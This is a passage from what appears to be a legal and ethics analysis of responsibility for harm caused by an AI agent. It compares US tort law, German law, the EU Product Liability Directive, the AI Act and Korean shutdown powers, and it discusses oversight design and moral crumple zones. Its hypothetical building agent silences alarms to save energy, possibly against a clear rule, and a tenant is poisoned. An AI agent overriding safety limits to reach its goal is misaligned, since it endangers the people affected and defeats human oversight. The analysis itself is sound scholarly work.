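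Supervision can become meaningless when a reviewer has too little time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The company is still responsible for the frozen accounts under data protection law, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the company designed the oversight badly.

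People may not hold a developer more responsible when its AI system leaves the operator less control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants monitor a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left some of them six possible actions, and others four, two or only one. Participants held the developer no more responsible when the system left them fewer choices. Jurors might react differently, since the participants were judging situations they had been part of.

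Here the gap does move from design to operation, but it is hard to see because someone seems to be responsible. The remedy is to match the duty to what that person can do. Fink's chapter on the EU AI Act examines effective oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The manager would need the power to suspend the agent without asking permission, an account of how it had gone wrong elsewhere, an alert whenever it touched an alarm, and enough time to respond.

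If the provider withheld any of these, it should answer for the manager's failure to act. The AI Act suggests the same, since *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires oversight to be effective. Sending the manager a long list of risks would not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on provider disclosure don't solve the problem of responsibility divided among many companies.

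### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say that the discussion so far has mostly concerned blame, which is only one of four gaps. The others involve people who can't explain what they did, public bodies that can't justify their decisions, and people who don't recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm. All four could appear in the building agent's case:

| Gap | Example | Effect of duties after release |
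|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody could have foreseen the first silenced alarm | Shrinks once a clear report arrives |
| Moral accountability | The manager can't tell the tenant why the alarm was off | Shrinks if the provider keeps logs and shares them |
| Public accountability | An authority received the reports but can't explain why it did nothing | Stays open unless the authority has to give reasons |
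| Active responsibility | Engineers think their job is only to save energy | Shrinks if someone has the job of looking for danger |

Given this division, compensation can't settle everything. Under strict liability, the tenant might receive full compensation without anyone explaining what happened or changing how the engineers work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the expectation that new liability rules will fix the whole problem. They also point out that these gaps are older than AI, since large bureaucracies can produce harm that no one person caused.

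The four gaps don't fully capture the crumple zone, where people blame the wrong person. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* usefully separates cases in which nobody can tell who is to blame from cases in which the wrong people have control. Better logs would help with the first problem, but the second requires giving the manager more control or removing the manager's duty.

### Do duties after release excuse careless design?

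If the law focuses on what providers do after release, they may take less care before it. A company could release an agent early, wait for complaints and fix whatever problems its customers found, making tenants unpaid test subjects. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, finds that companies already push responsibility onto operators and users, while AI providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm.

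Suppose a $6,000 test before release would have exposed the building agent's tendency, and skipping it creates $10,000 of expected injuries before the first report arrives. A provider liable only for ignoring reports would not pay for those injuries, so it would save money by skipping the test. A provider also liable for careless design would have a reason to run the test.

The law can avoid this problem by keeping both kinds of claim. The tenant could argue in one lawsuit that the provider released a badly designed agent and that the provider then failed to act on the reports. The tenant would be compensated only once, but would not have to choose between the two arguments at the start.

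Bringing the claims together also makes it harder for the provider to defend itself. If it answers the design claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen a silenced alarm, then the first report was important news that it should have acted on quickly. If it answers the claim about the reports by arguing that they revealed nothing new, it admits that it knew about the danger when it released the agent.

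The provider's one consistent answer would be that it knew about a small risk at release, reasonably judged that the benefits were greater, and received no more reports than it expected. A court could then examine that judgment directly, including whether the provider told customers about the risk. If the provider had expected one report a year, the answer would be hard to believe after three similar reports within two weeks.

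The Michigan Supreme Court worried in *Gregory* that evidence about later events would confuse jurors judging the original design. A judge could reduce that risk by asking the jury separate questions about the agent at release, the provider's response to the reports, and whether a better response would have prevented the poisoning. Under the EU's Directive the two claims largely merge, since a court can consider both the original design and any missing safety update when deciding whether the agent was defective.

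### The building agent from release to day 48

The table covers a case in which the provider read all three reports and did nothing, the agent went on the market after December 8, 2026, and national law has adopted the Product Liability Directive. For the AI Act, it covers only a high-risk agent, at a time when the postponed duties already apply.

| Regime | Release | Day 20: first report | Day 34: third report | Day 48: poisoning |
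|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tort law | Provider must take reasonable care in design and testing, and warn of foreseeable dangers | Provider should investigate. It may have to restrict the agent if the court treats hosting as continuing control | Provider should probably warn all 400 customers. A duty to restrict or suspend is unsettled | Provider pays if the agent was defective at release, or if carelessness, including a failure to warn, caused the injury. A careless manager may share the cost |
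| German negligence law | Provider must design carefully and plan to monitor | Provider must assess the report and look for similar cases | Provider must warn, and perhaps restrict the agent if a warning would not protect tenants | Provider pays if its carelessness caused the injury |
| Product Liability Directive | No duty to act, but the provider is liable for defects | No duty to update, but a missing safety update can make the agent defective | The same. The reports become evidence | Provider pays without proof of fault if a defect caused the injury |
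| AI Act | Provider must build in human oversight and a way to stop | The manager who reported must suspend the agent and notify the provider and authority. Provider must investigate | Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent if it breaches the Act | Provider must report the poisoning. Companies may face fines, but the Act gives the tenant no damages |
| Korea's emergency shutdown power | Government can only recommend a shutdown function | Agency can ask for a shutdown if it considers it necessary to prevent imminent harm | The same, with stronger evidence | Agency can act to prevent another poisoning. The power does not compensate the tenant |

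Before the poisoning, the most useful regimes in the table are those that require or allow someone to stop the agent. Afterwards, the tenant needs one of the regimes in the first three rows. The two kinds of regime can therefore complement each other. In a European country, for example, the authority could fine the provider for not correcting the agent while the tenant claimed compensation under the Directive.

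The American result depends most on unsettled law. If a court held that the provider only had to warn, the tenant would have to show that the manager would have read the warning and acted on it before day 48. If the court held that the provider had to restrict the agent, the tenant would only have to show that blocking its access would have kept the alarm working in time. Much of this argument would not arise under the EU Directive, but the tenant would still have to show a defect and a link to the injury. The provider could also try the development risks defence, though three reports about an agent it still controlled would make that very difficult.

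If the agent is not high-risk, nearly everything in the AI Act row no longer applies. The tenant could still seek compensation, but the law would do much less to prevent the injury.

### Who deserves blame

The provider bears most of the legal liability for the poisoning, but a company acts through people. Suppose three support workers each read one report, passed it on and heard nothing more. An engineering manager saw all three reports on day 34 and postponed the repair until the next scheduled release. The support workers did their jobs. The manager knew enough to see the danger and could have restricted the agent, so the manager is to blame in the ordinary way and no responsibility gap remains.

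Now suppose each report went to a different team and nobody saw all three. A court could still hold the company liable for failing to bring them together, which would close the legal gap. But part of the moral gap would move inside the company, because it would be much harder to say which employee deserved blame, unless someone had the job of designing the reporting system and neglected it.

Baum and colleagues offer a way to look for the person responsible. They want people to set an agent's limits before it acts and to inspect its conduct afterwards, and they distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. For the building agent, that leads to four questions:

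- Did anyone specify that the alarms were off limits?
- Did the provider's engineers turn that rule into an effective control?
- Did the agent break the rule anyway?
- Did anyone check the logs?

The answers may point to different people. If the building's owner asked for maximum savings and never mentioned alarms, the owner may share some blame, though a provider that sells agents to run buildings should know to protect safety equipment without being asked. If the agent broke a clear rule in a way nobody could have expected, the first failure may be nobody's fault, but someone would still be at fault for leaving the logs unread.

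Vallor and Vierkant give a reason to find these people even after the company has paid. They argue that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible, but only if they are vulnerable to those they harm. Employees of a large provider may never meet a tenant or hear how angry they are, and a corporate fine may not affect the employees. Vallor and Vierkant see this lack of mutual vulnerability as the real responsibility gap. A duty to investigate could narrow it if someone with authority also had to explain the findings to the tenant and answer their questions.

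The provider could also appoint a safety officer to read every report, but this would help only if the officer could restrict the agent at once. If the officer needed permission from the head of sales and didn't get it until day 50, they would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they had no power to stop before then.
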